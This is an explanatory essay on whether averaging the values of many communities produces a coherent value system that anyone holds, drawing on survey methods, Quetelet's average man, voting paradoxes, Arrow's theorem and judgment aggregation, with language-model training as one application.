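# Averaging the Values of Many Traditions: Is the Result Coherent, and Does Anyone Hold It?

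## What does it mean to average the values of many communities?

A composite value system combines the values of several communities into a single set of answers. Pollsters come close to building one when they report what "the world" thinks about divorce or obedience. The developers of a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, may build one unintentionally, because they train the model on text from many societies.

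Critics can object that a composite of many communities' values may contradict itself, even if each community's views are consistent, and that it may not be held by any community. Neither objection shows whether a composite would last as well under pressure as a tradition that people live by.

Gardels argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that conceptions of the good life are too diverse to fit one universal model, and contrasts the individualism of Silicon Valley with Chinese ideas of social interdependence, while conceding that the contrast is crude. But disagreement alone does not show that values cannot be combined, since elections also begin with disagreement and still produce a result. Whether a composite of values fails depends on which values go into it and how they are combined.

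### Values, traditions and communities

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty is a value because it matters at work, at school and among strangers. A norm covers only particular actions, such as whether a guest should take off their shoes.

People rarely act on one value at a time. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while limiting pleasure, novelty and independence. The trade-off among these values guides the churchgoer, so a list of values explains little without their order of importance. A value system is therefore a set of answers to many value questions together with the priorities among them. Two communities can hold the same ten values and still judge the same act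 differently because they rank those values differently.

Such trade-offs do not imply a contradiction. Schwartz (2022) points out that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A value system is coherent when its judgments can all be true together and its preferences are not circular. It is coherent to love both adventure and security, but not to believe both that all killing is wrong and that some killing is right.

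A tradition is a set of values and norms that a community passes on and that its members use to judge conduct. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* surveys, sees morality as a kind of know-how that people acquire within a community whose language and shared standards shape their judgment. If he is right, survey answers capture only part of a tradition, because they leave out the practice of applying its values.

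A community is a group of people who share a tradition and pass it on. It may be a village, a religious order or a nation, and its members need not agree on everything. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) treats a community's values as a revisable first guess about what a member values, which the member's own stated values override. Most of the available data describe countries, which are a rough stand-in for communities because one country can contain several traditions and one tradition can cross many borders.

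### From people to a row of numbers

The largest source of such data is the World Values Survey, which has polled the public in many countries since the early 1980s. Its seventh round, between 2017 and 2022, collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). To place a country on the survey's cultural map, statisticians use ten indicators, including trust in other people, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride and the acceptability of abortion (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). They reduce the ten to two scores by factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scales along which many answers move together. Then they average the scores of all respondents in the country, with weights that correct for the make-up of the sample.

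One of the two scales runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks the role of religious doctrine. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), tracks how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. Each country is a point with two coordinates, which are already averages over its people before anyone averages countries.

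Respondents to Schwartz's questionnaire read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich or someone who wants justice even for strangers. For each description, they choose one of six answers to the question "How much like you is this person?" Researchers score the answers from one to six and group them into ten basic values, such as power, benevolence and tradition.

Some respondents rate nearly everything high and others keep to the middle of the scale, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's general level. Suppose one respondent rates three portraits 6, 6 and 4, and another rates them 4, 4 and 2. Subtracting each person's mean gives +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33 for both. The two people have the same priorities but use the scale differently.

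A composite also depends on which questions are asked and who answers them. Schwartz cites a test of a popular four-item measure of materialism, in which replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. Geert Hofstede, who pioneered describing national cultures along a few measured dimensions, insists on matched samples, meaning groups alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He criticised two researchers who had compared the scores of 329 students at a university in the United Arab Emirates with those of company employees from around 1970 and were surprised that the scores differed.

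### Four ways to combine

An aggregation rule turns many individual or group views into one collective view. An invented example shows how much the collective view depends on the rule. Three communities, Hill, River and Coast, rate their agreement with three statements from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counts as a yes.

1. An adult must do whatever a parent may properly ask.
2. A parent may properly ask a child who works abroad to come home.
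3. A child who works abroad must come home if a parent asks.

| Community | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| River | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Coast | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Anyone who accepts statements 1 and 2 must accept 3, and all three communities' views are consistent with this. Hill accepts all the statements. River thinks that parents may ask but that asking does not bind. Coast thinks that proper requests bind but that this request is improper.

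Averaging the three communities' scores in each column gives 6, 7 and 3, a point called the centroid. These scores are moderate as numbers, but read as yes, yes and no, they contradict each other. For a daughter working abroad, they imply that she must do whatever her father may properly ask, that he may properly ask her to return, and that she need not return. Taking the median, the middle score in each column, gives 8, 8 and 1, which makes the contradiction stronger.

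**The majority answer to each question.** Hill and Coast accept statement 1, Hill and River accept statement 2, and River and Coast reject statement 3. The outcome is again yes, yes and no, which belongs to a well-studied family of voting paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out two good arguments for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and, when an option gains support, never moves against it and breaks any tie in its favour. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that if voters judge a matter of fact independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. But both arguments concern a single yes-or-no question, whereas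 a value system answers many connected ones. Condorcet's argument also assumes that there is a fact to be right about and that voters judge independently, but neighbouring traditions have borrowed from each other for centuries.

**A weighted sum of strengths of preference** measures how strongly a community cares by how far its score lies above or below 5. Hill's strengths are +4, +3 and +2, River's are −4, +5 and −4, and Coast's are +3, −2 and −4. With equal weights, the sums are +3, +6 and −6. A complete set of answers gains points equal to the size of each sum it agrees with and loses points equal to the size of each sum it opposes. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight sets, but someone has to exclude the contradictory one (yes, yes, no) beforehand, or it would win with 15 points. Among the other seven, River's set (no, yes, no) comes first with 9 points, against 3 each for Hill's and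 Coast's.

If Hill has twice as many people and therefore gets double weight, the sums become +7, +9 and −4, and Hill's set wins with 12 points to River's 6. The scores don't determine which weights are right, and a 9 on the Hill may not express the same strength of feeling as a 9 on the Coast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names this second problem as the key challenge for any method that combines grades, and it applies to the mean as much as to the weighted sum.

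**A mixture.** The composite keeps the three value systems whole and answers as Hill, River and Coast would, each a third of the time. Every answer to the daughter then comes with reasons that fit it, but she may get a different answer if she asks again. Averaging the mixture's scores separately for each statement gives 6, 7 and 3, exactly the centroid. To tell a mixture from a blend, one therefore has to look at which answers occur together.

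### Three separate tests

Whether anyone holds a composite, whether it is coherent, and whether it is stable are different questions. In the example, the first two have different answers.

| Procedure | Result | Does a community hold it? | Is it coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of scores | 6, 7, 3 | No | Not once the scores become yes or no |
| Majority on each question | yes, yes, no | No | No |
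| Weighted sum, equal weights | no, yes, no | Yes, River | Yes |
| Mixture, equal shares | Three whole systems | Each part, but not the whole | Each part |

A set of values can be coherent even if nobody holds it. Rejecting all three statements, for example, involves no contradiction, but none of the three communities does so. People can also hold values that are inconsistent. A real community can preach statements 1 and 2 on holy days and deny statement 3 whenever its own children prosper abroad. The fact that people hold a view is evidence that they can live with it, which doesn't require the view to be consistent.

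Stability under pressure means keeping the same values when faced with argument, insistence, temptation, rewording or unfamiliar cases. A table of scores can't show it, because testing it requires asking again under harder conditions. A program that always printed yes, yes and no would be perfectly stable, but its answers would be incoherent and no human would hold them. River's view is coherent and has adherents, but its elders might drop it the first time a visitor insisted. Changing one's values is not always a weakness, though. MacIntyre holds that people make progress by rejecting or reinterpreting parts of what they inherited and putting the changes to the rest of their community for assessment. A test of stability therefore has to distinguish giving way to a good reason from giving way to nagging.

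### How a language model comes to have values at all

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they collect a very large body of text, much of it from books and websites. Software gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually follows. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage in the manner of similar texts. Pretraining does not reward agreement between texts, and it trains the model to predict a sermon from the Hill and an advice column from the River in the same way.

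A pretrained model can continue text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example instructions paired with good responses, and then apply preference tuning. Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This step introduces the values of the raters and of whoever wrote their guidelines.

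Sorensen (2025) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, that pretrained models better matched the spread of human answers, while current ways of teaching models to follow instructions reduced that spread and often left one answer where many were valid.

What comes out at the end could be any of four things, which the three communities again help to picture.

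- **Many traditions.** The model keeps Hill, River and Coast as whole systems and answers as one or another, perhaps depending on which community the user names.
- **Their average.** Whoever asks, the answers sit near 6, 7 and 3.
- **One dominant tradition.** The model answers as River would, because River wrote most of the text or supplied most of the raters. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found something of this kind in three models, which, when a prompt about everyday manners named no country, behaved much as if it had named the United States.
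- **A pattern found in none.** The answers match no community and do not lie at the middle of them either. The research in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) points this way, since models' verdicts on moral dilemmas bore only sparse and inconsistent relations to the values of the people who spoke the language in question.

An average usually matches no community either, but on every question it must lie between the lowest and highest community scores. A model that rated statement 3 at 9, when the communities range from 1 to 7, could not be averaging them. A single model may also fit several descriptions, answering from one dominant tradition by default and switching to another when a user names a country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the default answers of 21 models, meaning those given when a prompt names no country, community or persona, and found them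 much alike in almost all of the languages tested. This similarity does not show which description is right, because shared training text could produce it whether the models had absorbed an average, a dominant tradition or a new pattern of their own.

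## Why can an average describe no one?

The centroid of Hill, River and Coast, at 6, 7 and 3, matches none of the three communities. Averages worked out one question at a time often match no one. Scholars first argued about why this happens in the nineteenth century, in debates about human bodies.

### The average man and the average triangle

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet made the "average man" the central figure of a new science of society in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, published in French in 1835. He took the idea from astronomy. When astronomers measure a star's position many times, the results scatter around their mean in a bell-shaped pattern, and the mean is a good estimate of where the star is. Quetelet later showed that the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers scatter in much the same way, as if someone had measured a single soldier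 many times with some error. He concluded that each people has a type and that individuals are variations on it.

The analogy is imperfect because errors in measuring a star's position scatter around one true value, whereas each of the 5,738 soldiers has his own chest size. Even if chest sizes and heights each follow a bell curve, there may be no soldier with both the mean chest size and the mean height.

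Quetelet nevertheless thought that the average man, once completely determined, would be "the type of perfection", and that any departure from his proportions would be deformity or disease. According to Jahoda's *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (2015), Quetelet first regarded the average man as a fiction but later as a real type, the most moral, intelligent and beautiful member of his group, which could be a tribe, a nation or all of humanity.

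The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot observed that averaging the sides of right triangles need not give another right triangle. For example, averaging a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides 5, 12 and 13 gives sides of 4, 8 and 9. In a right triangle, the squares of the two short sides add up to the square of the long side, but here 16 + 64 is 80 and 9 squared is 81, so the widest angle is about 90.9 degrees instead of 90.

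Averaging the sides of right triangles with different shapes always makes the long side too long for a right triangle. Suppose a walker goes in a straight line to a point 3 miles east and 4 north, which is 5 miles, and then in a straight line to a point another 5 miles east and 12 north, which is 13. She has walked 18 miles. The direct route from start to finish, 8 miles east and 16 north, is only about 17.9, because a path with a bend in it is longer than a straight one. Halving these distances gives the average triangle, which has short sides of 4 and 8 and a long side of 9, when in a right triangle it would be about 8.94. The path is straight only if both stretches run in the same direction, which means that the two triangles have the same shape.

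Cournot noticed that averaging works better for angles. The angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees, and so do their averages. The two triangles above have angles of roughly 37, 53 and 90 degrees and 23, 67 and 90 degrees, which average to 30, 60 and 90. These averages give a right triangle, but the averaged sides do not fit it. The areas do not agree either, since the two triangles have a mean area of 18 and the triangle with sides 4, 8 and 9 has an area of almost exactly 16. Whether the average keeps a property that the triangles share depends on which of their features one averages.

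Cournot thought the same thing could happen with living bodies. If someone measured the organs of many animals of one species, the mean sizes might not fit together or might not keep an animal alive. He called the average man "simply impossible", then said more cautiously that nobody had yet given grounds for thinking him possible. He did not reject averages in general. A change in the mean height of conscripts, for instance, can show that a population's health is improving or declining, even if no conscript is exactly that height.

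### When averaging stays inside a set

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, so a straight line between any two members stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but its rim alone is not, because a line between two points on the rim cuts across the inside. If a set is not convex, some averages of its members fall outside it, though others may stay inside. For example, right triangles do not form a convex set, but triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 6, 8, 10 average to 4.5, 6 and 7.5, which is another right triangle.

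Rules that set limits or fix totals produce convex sets, in which the average of any permitted choices is also permitted. If every community divides its budget into shares that add up to 100%, the average shares also add up to 100%. But when a rule offers separate alternatives, the average may be none of them. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and the average is the middle of the road. The same is true of yes-or-no answers, since halfway between yes and no is neither.

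The value systems that communities actually hold form a set of separate points with gaps between them. Such a set is not convex if it has more than one point, so an average of real value systems may not be one that any community holds. The average may still be coherent, because the set of coherent value systems includes some that nobody holds. Whether averaging preserves coherence depends on the rules that connect the questions.

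### Four thousand airmen

More than a century after Quetelet, Daniels (1952), a lieutenant in the United States Air Force, looked for the average man in *The "Average Man"?*. He used a 1950 survey of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing design. Retellings of the study differ on what counted as average, but its appendix defines a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the men were spread) of the mean. The limits were slightly wider in practice because the data were in whole centimetres. For height, they ran from about 174 to 178 centimetres.

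Roughly a quarter to a third of the men were average on each measurement taken alone, except for the neck, where 42% were. Daniels then applied the measurements one after another, keeping only the men who had been average on all of them so far. The last column of the table, calculated from his counts, shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated.

| Measurement | Men average on this alone | Men average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
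|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

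None of the 4,063 men in Daniels's data was average on all ten measurements, a famous result that simple arithmetic predicts. If a man has a 30% chance of being average on each of ten unrelated measurements, his chance of being average on all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Among 4,063 men, that predicts about 0.02 average men. But 28 men were still average after five measurements, where unrelated measurements would have left about six. Body measurements are correlated, because tall men tend to have long arms and legs. People's values are correlated too, which makes near-average people more common than chance would suggest, though in Daniels's data the correlation was not enough to leave anyone average on all ten measurements.

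The answer also depends on how strictly one defines average. If Daniels had accepted everyone within one full standard deviation of the mean, about 68% of the men would have passed each measurement, and around 90 men would have passed all ten even if the measurements had been unrelated. Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who passed nine rounds. This man was much closer to the average than most of his colleagues, but he fell within the middle 40% of the whole group on only 62 of the measurements. He was smaller than that on 29 and larger on nine.

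### Winners without voters

Values are often given as yes-or-no answers, and the majority answer then takes the place of the mean. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that each answer in a set can win its vote even though nobody voted for the whole set. The paper's smallest example without ties for last place has 13 voters, who could vote yes or no on three propositions as follows.

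| Combination | Votes |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 |
| no, yes, no | 3 |
| no, no, yes | 3 |
| yes, yes, no | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 1 |
| no, no, no | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 0 |

The first proposition fails by seven votes to six, and the other two pass by the same margin. The outcome is no, yes, yes, the only combination that nobody chose. Each answer has a majority behind it, but no voter belongs to all three majorities. This is not contradictory, because the propositions need not be logically connected. Brams and colleagues prove that Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences run in a circle, is a special case of this paradox.

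Shifting majorities also appear in real votes. In 1993 the United States House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and, three months later, the North American Free Trade Agreement. The budget passed with the votes of 84% of Democrats and no Republicans, and the trade agreement with those of 75% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats. Only 18% of members voted for both policies the House passed, while 36% voted only for the trade agreement and 32% only for the budget.

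In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from child care and alcohol to term limits. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions passed and 17 failed. None of these voters had voted for the winning side on all 28.

The paper itself describes the fact that no voter chose the winning combination as "no great surprise". Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so at least 99% of them would have had no voters even if every voter had chosen a different one. A voter who skipped even one proposition also could not match the winning combination, and between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters skipped any given proposition. The combinations that attracted many voters were simple. About 1.7% of voters chose no on everything and 0.2% chose yes on everything, while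 0.29% followed all the recommendations of the *Los Angeles Times*.

Three of the propositions were environmental bond issues, and the result on these is harder to dismiss because three questions allow only eight combinations. Each combination would receive 12.5% if voters were spread evenly. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% said yes to all three bonds and 25% said no to all three. Majority voting on each question produced a compromise between these two large groups.

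Brams and colleagues consider the winning combination a hodgepodge because it favours the environment on two bonds and opposes it on the other. That is a fair complaint about policy, but the combination is coherent. A voter who cared about the environment but thought the rejected bond was a waste of money could hold this view, and some voters did choose it, though it was unpopular.

### Near everyone but held by no one

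The California ballot shows why we should be careful about claiming that nobody holds a composite. If a questionnaire is long enough, almost any exact set of answers will match nobody's. The members of a close-knit village would probably all differ somewhere from the village's average, but that would not mean the village has no shared values. Requiring an exact match is too strict, so it is better to measure how far a composite lies from the value systems that people do hold.

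One common measure takes the gap between two value systems on each question, squares it, and adds up the squares. On a single question, let x and y be the scores of two communities picked at random, and let c be the mean score of all the communities. Then

(x − y)² = (x − c)² + (y − c)² − 2(x − c)(y − c).

On average, the squared distance from the centroid to a community is half the squared distance between two communities picked at random. On a single question, the squared distance between two communities is the sum of their squared distances to the mean, minus twice the product of their gaps from the mean. Gaps above and below the mean cancel out and the two picks are independent, so the product averages to zero. That leaves two equal terms, each the average squared distance from a community to the mean. Squared distances add up across questions, so the result also holds for a whole questionnaire.

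In the example of the three communities, the squared distances to the centroid are 26 for Hill, 38 for River and 24 for Coast, which average about 29. The squared distances between communities are 104 for Hill and River, 62 for Hill and Coast, and 98 for River and Coast. Two random picks can also be the same community, at a distance of zero. With those cases included, the average squared distance between picks is about 59, twice the average to the centroid. With only pairs of different communities, it is 88, and the centroid compares even better.

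Moving from the centroid to any other point raises the average squared distance to the communities by exactly the square of the distance moved, so no other point has as low an average. Coast is the community nearest to the centroid, but adopting its scores as the common view would raise the average squared distance from 29 to 53. The same rule means that each community's squared distance to the centroid is smaller than its average squared distance to the three communities, itself included. Even for River, the outlier, the two figures are 38 and 67.

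Majority votes have a similar property. Brams and colleagues scored each combination of answers by adding a point for every answer it shared with a voter and subtracting a point for every answer that differed. They proved that the combination of majority answers always has the highest total. In the example with 13 voters, that combination, which nobody chose, matches 21 of the 39 individual answers, while each of the three most popular combinations matches 20.

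An average can describe no one and still be the best single approximation to everyone. Suppose Daniels's ten measurements had been unrelated, with each expressed in standard deviations. A typical airman would then be about 3.2 units from the average man and about 4.5 units from another airman. Almost no airman would be close to the average man, yet the average man would be closer to nearly every airman than most other airmen were. For the same reason, a language model whose answers lay near the middle could look fairly close to every country in a comparison of survey scores without matching any of them.

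But people don't always want to be close on average. Suppose that half the communities score 0 on a question and half score 10. The centroid is 5, and its squared distance to every community is 25, while the average between two random communities is 50. Yet no community scores 5, and every community agrees completely with half the world. The voters on the environmental bonds were in a similar position, since a majority belonged to one of two camps whose members agreed with each other on all three questions. Someone who wants allies will prefer a camp to the middle, even though the middle is closer on average to the whole population.

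A distance also does not show which gaps matter. The triangle with sides 4, 8 and 9 is not a right triangle, though shortening its longest side by less than 0.06 would make it one. Similarly, a composite might match a vegetarian community's values on 99 of 100 questions and differ only in approving of eating meat. Its distance from the community would be small, but the community would not recognise it as its own. A value system includes priorities, but the measure treats all questions alike unless someone decides which deserve more weight.

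How much the remaining distance matters depends on what the average is for. The average height is the best guess at the height of an unknown airman, but it is a poor height for a doorway, because a doorway causes trouble only when it is too low. In Daniels's example, a doorway exactly as tall as the average man, about 5 feet 9 inches, makes roughly half the men stoop, while one that suits a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of them through upright.

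Even Quetelet saw a limit of this kind. He wrote that a doctor visiting a stranger can judge the pulse and breathing only by comparing them with those of the average man. He warned that this may lead to serious mistakes, since laws about masses of people are "essentially imperfect when applied to individuals", and recommended that people record their own normal values while healthy so that a doctor could use those instead. The average is a reasonable standard for a patient the doctor knows nothing about, but it becomes a worse one as she learns more about the patient.

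## When do consistent views combine into a contradictory one?

The winning combination on the three Californian bonds was unpopular but coherent, because each bond could pass or fail regardless of the other two. But the answers to many questions about values constrain each other. A community that puts loyalty before honesty, and honesty before mercy, must also put loyalty before mercy. When questions are connected like this, the views of several communities can each be consistent and still combine into one that contradicts itself.

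### Rankings that run in a circle

Suppose that Hill, River and Coast each rank three values.

| Community | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | loyalty | honesty | mercy |
| River | honesty | mercy | loyalty |
| Coast | mercy | loyalty | honesty |

Hill and Coast put loyalty above honesty, Hill and River put honesty above mercy, and River and Coast put mercy above loyalty. A composite that follows the majority on each pair therefore ranks loyalty above honesty, honesty above mercy, and mercy above loyalty. This ranking is circular, although two of the three communities support each preference in it and no community's own ranking is circular. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in the same essay as his jury theorem.

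A magistrate who used the composite to decide which value should prevail in a hard case would get no answer, because each value loses to another. She could compare two values and set the winner against the third, but the value introduced last would always win, so whoever set the order would choose the result. If she starts with loyalty and honesty, loyalty wins and then loses to mercy. If she starts with honesty and mercy, honesty wins and then loses to loyalty.

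### Arrow's theorem

The circle might be a fault of majority voting alone. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all possible rules for turning several rankings into one. He set five conditions, which for communities that rank values come to this:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, however much the communities disagree (universal domain).
- The composite ranks all the values, and its ranking never runs in a circle (ordering).
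- If every community puts one value above another, so does the composite (the weak Pareto principle).
- The composite's order between two values depends only on how the communities order those two, and not on where they place any other value (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single community gets its way on every pair of values whatever the others think (non-dictatorship).

Majority voting meets all five conditions when there are only two values, but Arrow proved that no rule does when there are three or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result also applies to rankings other than voters' preferences, including conflicting rankings of values that someone wants to reconcile. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it still holds when each community can say how much more it cares about one value than another, as long as nobody can compare these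 strengths between communities.

Anyone who combines rankings must therefore give up at least one condition. Without the Pareto principle, a planner could meet the other four by imposing a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's views. Unanimity sometimes deserves little respect, as when two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. But when all communities agree on something for good reasons, a composite that overrules them is hard to defend as a composite of their values.

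Giving up a complete ranking is more appealing but achieves little. If the composite ranked one value above another only where all communities do, it would rank nothing, because Hill, River and Coast are not unanimous on any pair. A milder relaxation still requires the composite to compare every pair of values. If it ranks one value above a second and the second above a third, it must still rank the first above the third, but ties need not follow the same pattern. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule that meets Arrow's conditions of universal domain, Pareto and independence creates an oligarchy, a group of communities that settles any question on which its members agree and in which each member has a veto.

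Most familiar voting methods for three or more options give up independence instead. The Borda count awards points by position, so with three values the top one gets three points, the next two and the last one. In the example, each value gets six points, and the circle becomes a three-way tie. When there is no tie, the ranking of two values can depend on other values that seem irrelevant to the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, shown here with values in place of its letters.

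| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | courage | mercy | fairness | thrift |
| 6 | mercy | fairness | thrift | courage |
| 8 | fairness | mercy | courage | thrift |

Fairness comes first with 52 points and mercy second with 51. Mercy wins by 52 to 51 if the voter in the top row changes his ranking to mercy, courage, thrift, fairness. The composite's order of the two flips even though he ranks mercy above fairness both times and no one else changes their ranking. The rule also gives voters a reason to be dishonest, because a voter who holds the ranking in the table gets a result he prefers by submitting the changed one.

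### Consistent communities, contradictory judgments

Communities also judge claims to be true or false. Take three claims about parents and marriage.

- Duty: children owe their parents obedience.
- Scope: if children owe their parents obedience, it covers marriage.
- Spouse: a child must accept the parents' choice of spouse.

All three communities agree that the spouse claim is true if the duty and scope claims both are, and only then.

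| Community | Duty | Scope | Spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | yes | yes | yes |
| Coast | yes | no | no |
| River | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Coast expects children to obey their parents but leaves marriage to the couple. River thinks children owe no obedience, but that if they did, the duty would extend to marriage. Both views are consistent, and so is Hill's. But the composite, which takes the majority answer to each question, holds that children have a duty to obey, that this duty covers marriage, and that children may refuse the spouse their parents choose. The communities' views on the child who works abroad had the same pattern.

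Coast and River agree about the spouse for opposite reasons, since each accepts the claim the other denies. Voting on each claim separately counts their shared conclusion and also the two premises against it.

List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains that majority views can contradict each other when the questions include three or more claims that are inconsistent together, although any smaller selection of them is consistent. Accepting duty, accepting scope and denying the spouse claim form such a set. Majorities cannot accept both of two contradictory claims, because any two majorities share at least one community, which would have to contradict itself. Three majorities need not share a member. Here the majorities are Hill and Coast, Hill and River, and Coast and River, and no community belongs to all three.

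Legal scholars came across the problem in courts with several judges. In an example by Kornhauser and Sager, a defendant must pay damages only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another thinks the contract was valid but he kept it, and the third thinks he broke its terms but it was never valid. If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, he loses. Lawyers call this conflict between two procedures the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes how the philosopher Philip Pettit shifted attention from the two procedures to the contradiction among the claims that a group accepts. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma, and it can arise without any law or division into premises and conclusions.

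The claims also don't have to come up on the same day. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. A composite that answers questions one at a time can contradict itself in the same way, and nobody may notice until someone compares the answers.

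Circular rankings are a version of the same problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) treat a ranking as a set of judgments such as "loyalty ranks above honesty". The rule that rankings must not run in a circle links these judgments, just as the communities' shared principle links duty, scope and spouse. In the earlier example, majorities accept that loyalty ranks above honesty, honesty above mercy and mercy above loyalty. Any two of these judgments are consistent with each other, but the three together are not.

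### Why a different majority does not help

List and Pettit showed in 2002 that requiring more than a bare majority does not solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers groups that judge at least two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denials of these. Each value system being combined answers every question, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts. No rule that meets three conditions always produces a composite that does the same.

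- The rule accepts every possible combination of such value systems (universal domain).
- It gives all communities equal weight, so that the result stays the same if two of them exchange views (anonymity).
- The composite's answer on each claim depends only on which communities accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).

The marriage example contains most of the proof. Hill and Coast accept the duty claim, Hill and River accept the scope claim, and Coast and River accept that a child need not take the spouse the parents choose, so each claim has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter who the supporters are, and systematicity means it doesn't matter what the claim is about, so the rule must accept all three claims or none.

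If the composite accepts all three claims, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must still answer every question, so it has to accept that a child may not refuse, because it has not accepted that a child may. But that follows only if children owe obedience, which the composite has not accepted either. The composite therefore fails whether the rule requires one, two or three supporters for a claim.

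The argument extends to larger groups. Adding two communities, one that accepts the duty, scope and spouse claims and one that rejects them all, gives each of the three claims in the proof one more supporter, so they still have equal support. Repeating this step covers every odd number of communities from three up. For an even number, List and Pettit split the communities equally between accepting and denying the spouse claim. A rule that treats all claims alike must then accept both the claim and its denial or leave the question open.

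Systematicity is the hardest of the theorem's conditions to defend, because a community could reasonably want stricter standards for some claims than for others. Mongin writes that the condition has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorems therefore drop it and keep only independence, which requires the answer on each claim to depend only on the communities' views of that claim. Independence is easier to defend because, without it, whoever draws up the list of claims could change the answer on one by adding or removing others.

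The central later result, which Mongin calls the canonical theorem, adds two conditions. The rule must accept whatever all communities accept, and it must never stop accepting a claim because the claim has gained a supporter. If a chain of implications leads from any claim to any other, with the help of further claims on the list, the only rule that meets all the conditions lets one community decide everything. The court case has such chains if the judges also vote on the legal doctrine that connects the claims. If the claims are more loosely linked, other rules also meet the conditions.

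### The ways out and what they cost

Some agreement among the communities can prevent the contradiction. Suppose the question is how much say parents should have in a marriage, and the options, from least to most, are none, advice, a veto and the whole decision. A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, and that, with an odd number of members, the middle member's favourite beats every other option.

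Loyalty, honesty and mercy cannot be arranged on a line that makes every community's preferences single-peaked. One of the three has to be in the middle, and a community with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last. But Hill ranks mercy last, River ranks loyalty last and Coast ranks honesty last. Degrees of one thing, such as parental control, have a natural order that different kinds of goods lack. A condition weaker than single-peakedness is still enough to prevent majority cycles. Sen proved in 1966 that they do not occur if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks third.

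Discussion may create such agreement. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reports on nine Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings and debated an issue for a weekend. The polls covered 13 issues, from energy provision in Texas to the future of the Australian monarchy. Afterwards, participants' preferences tended to be closer to single-peaked, even though they had not reached a consensus. The change was greater among participants who ended up better informed, and smaller on prominent issues such as the monarchy, where people presumably already had firmer opinions. Members of a tradition are likely to hold its central values more firmly still.

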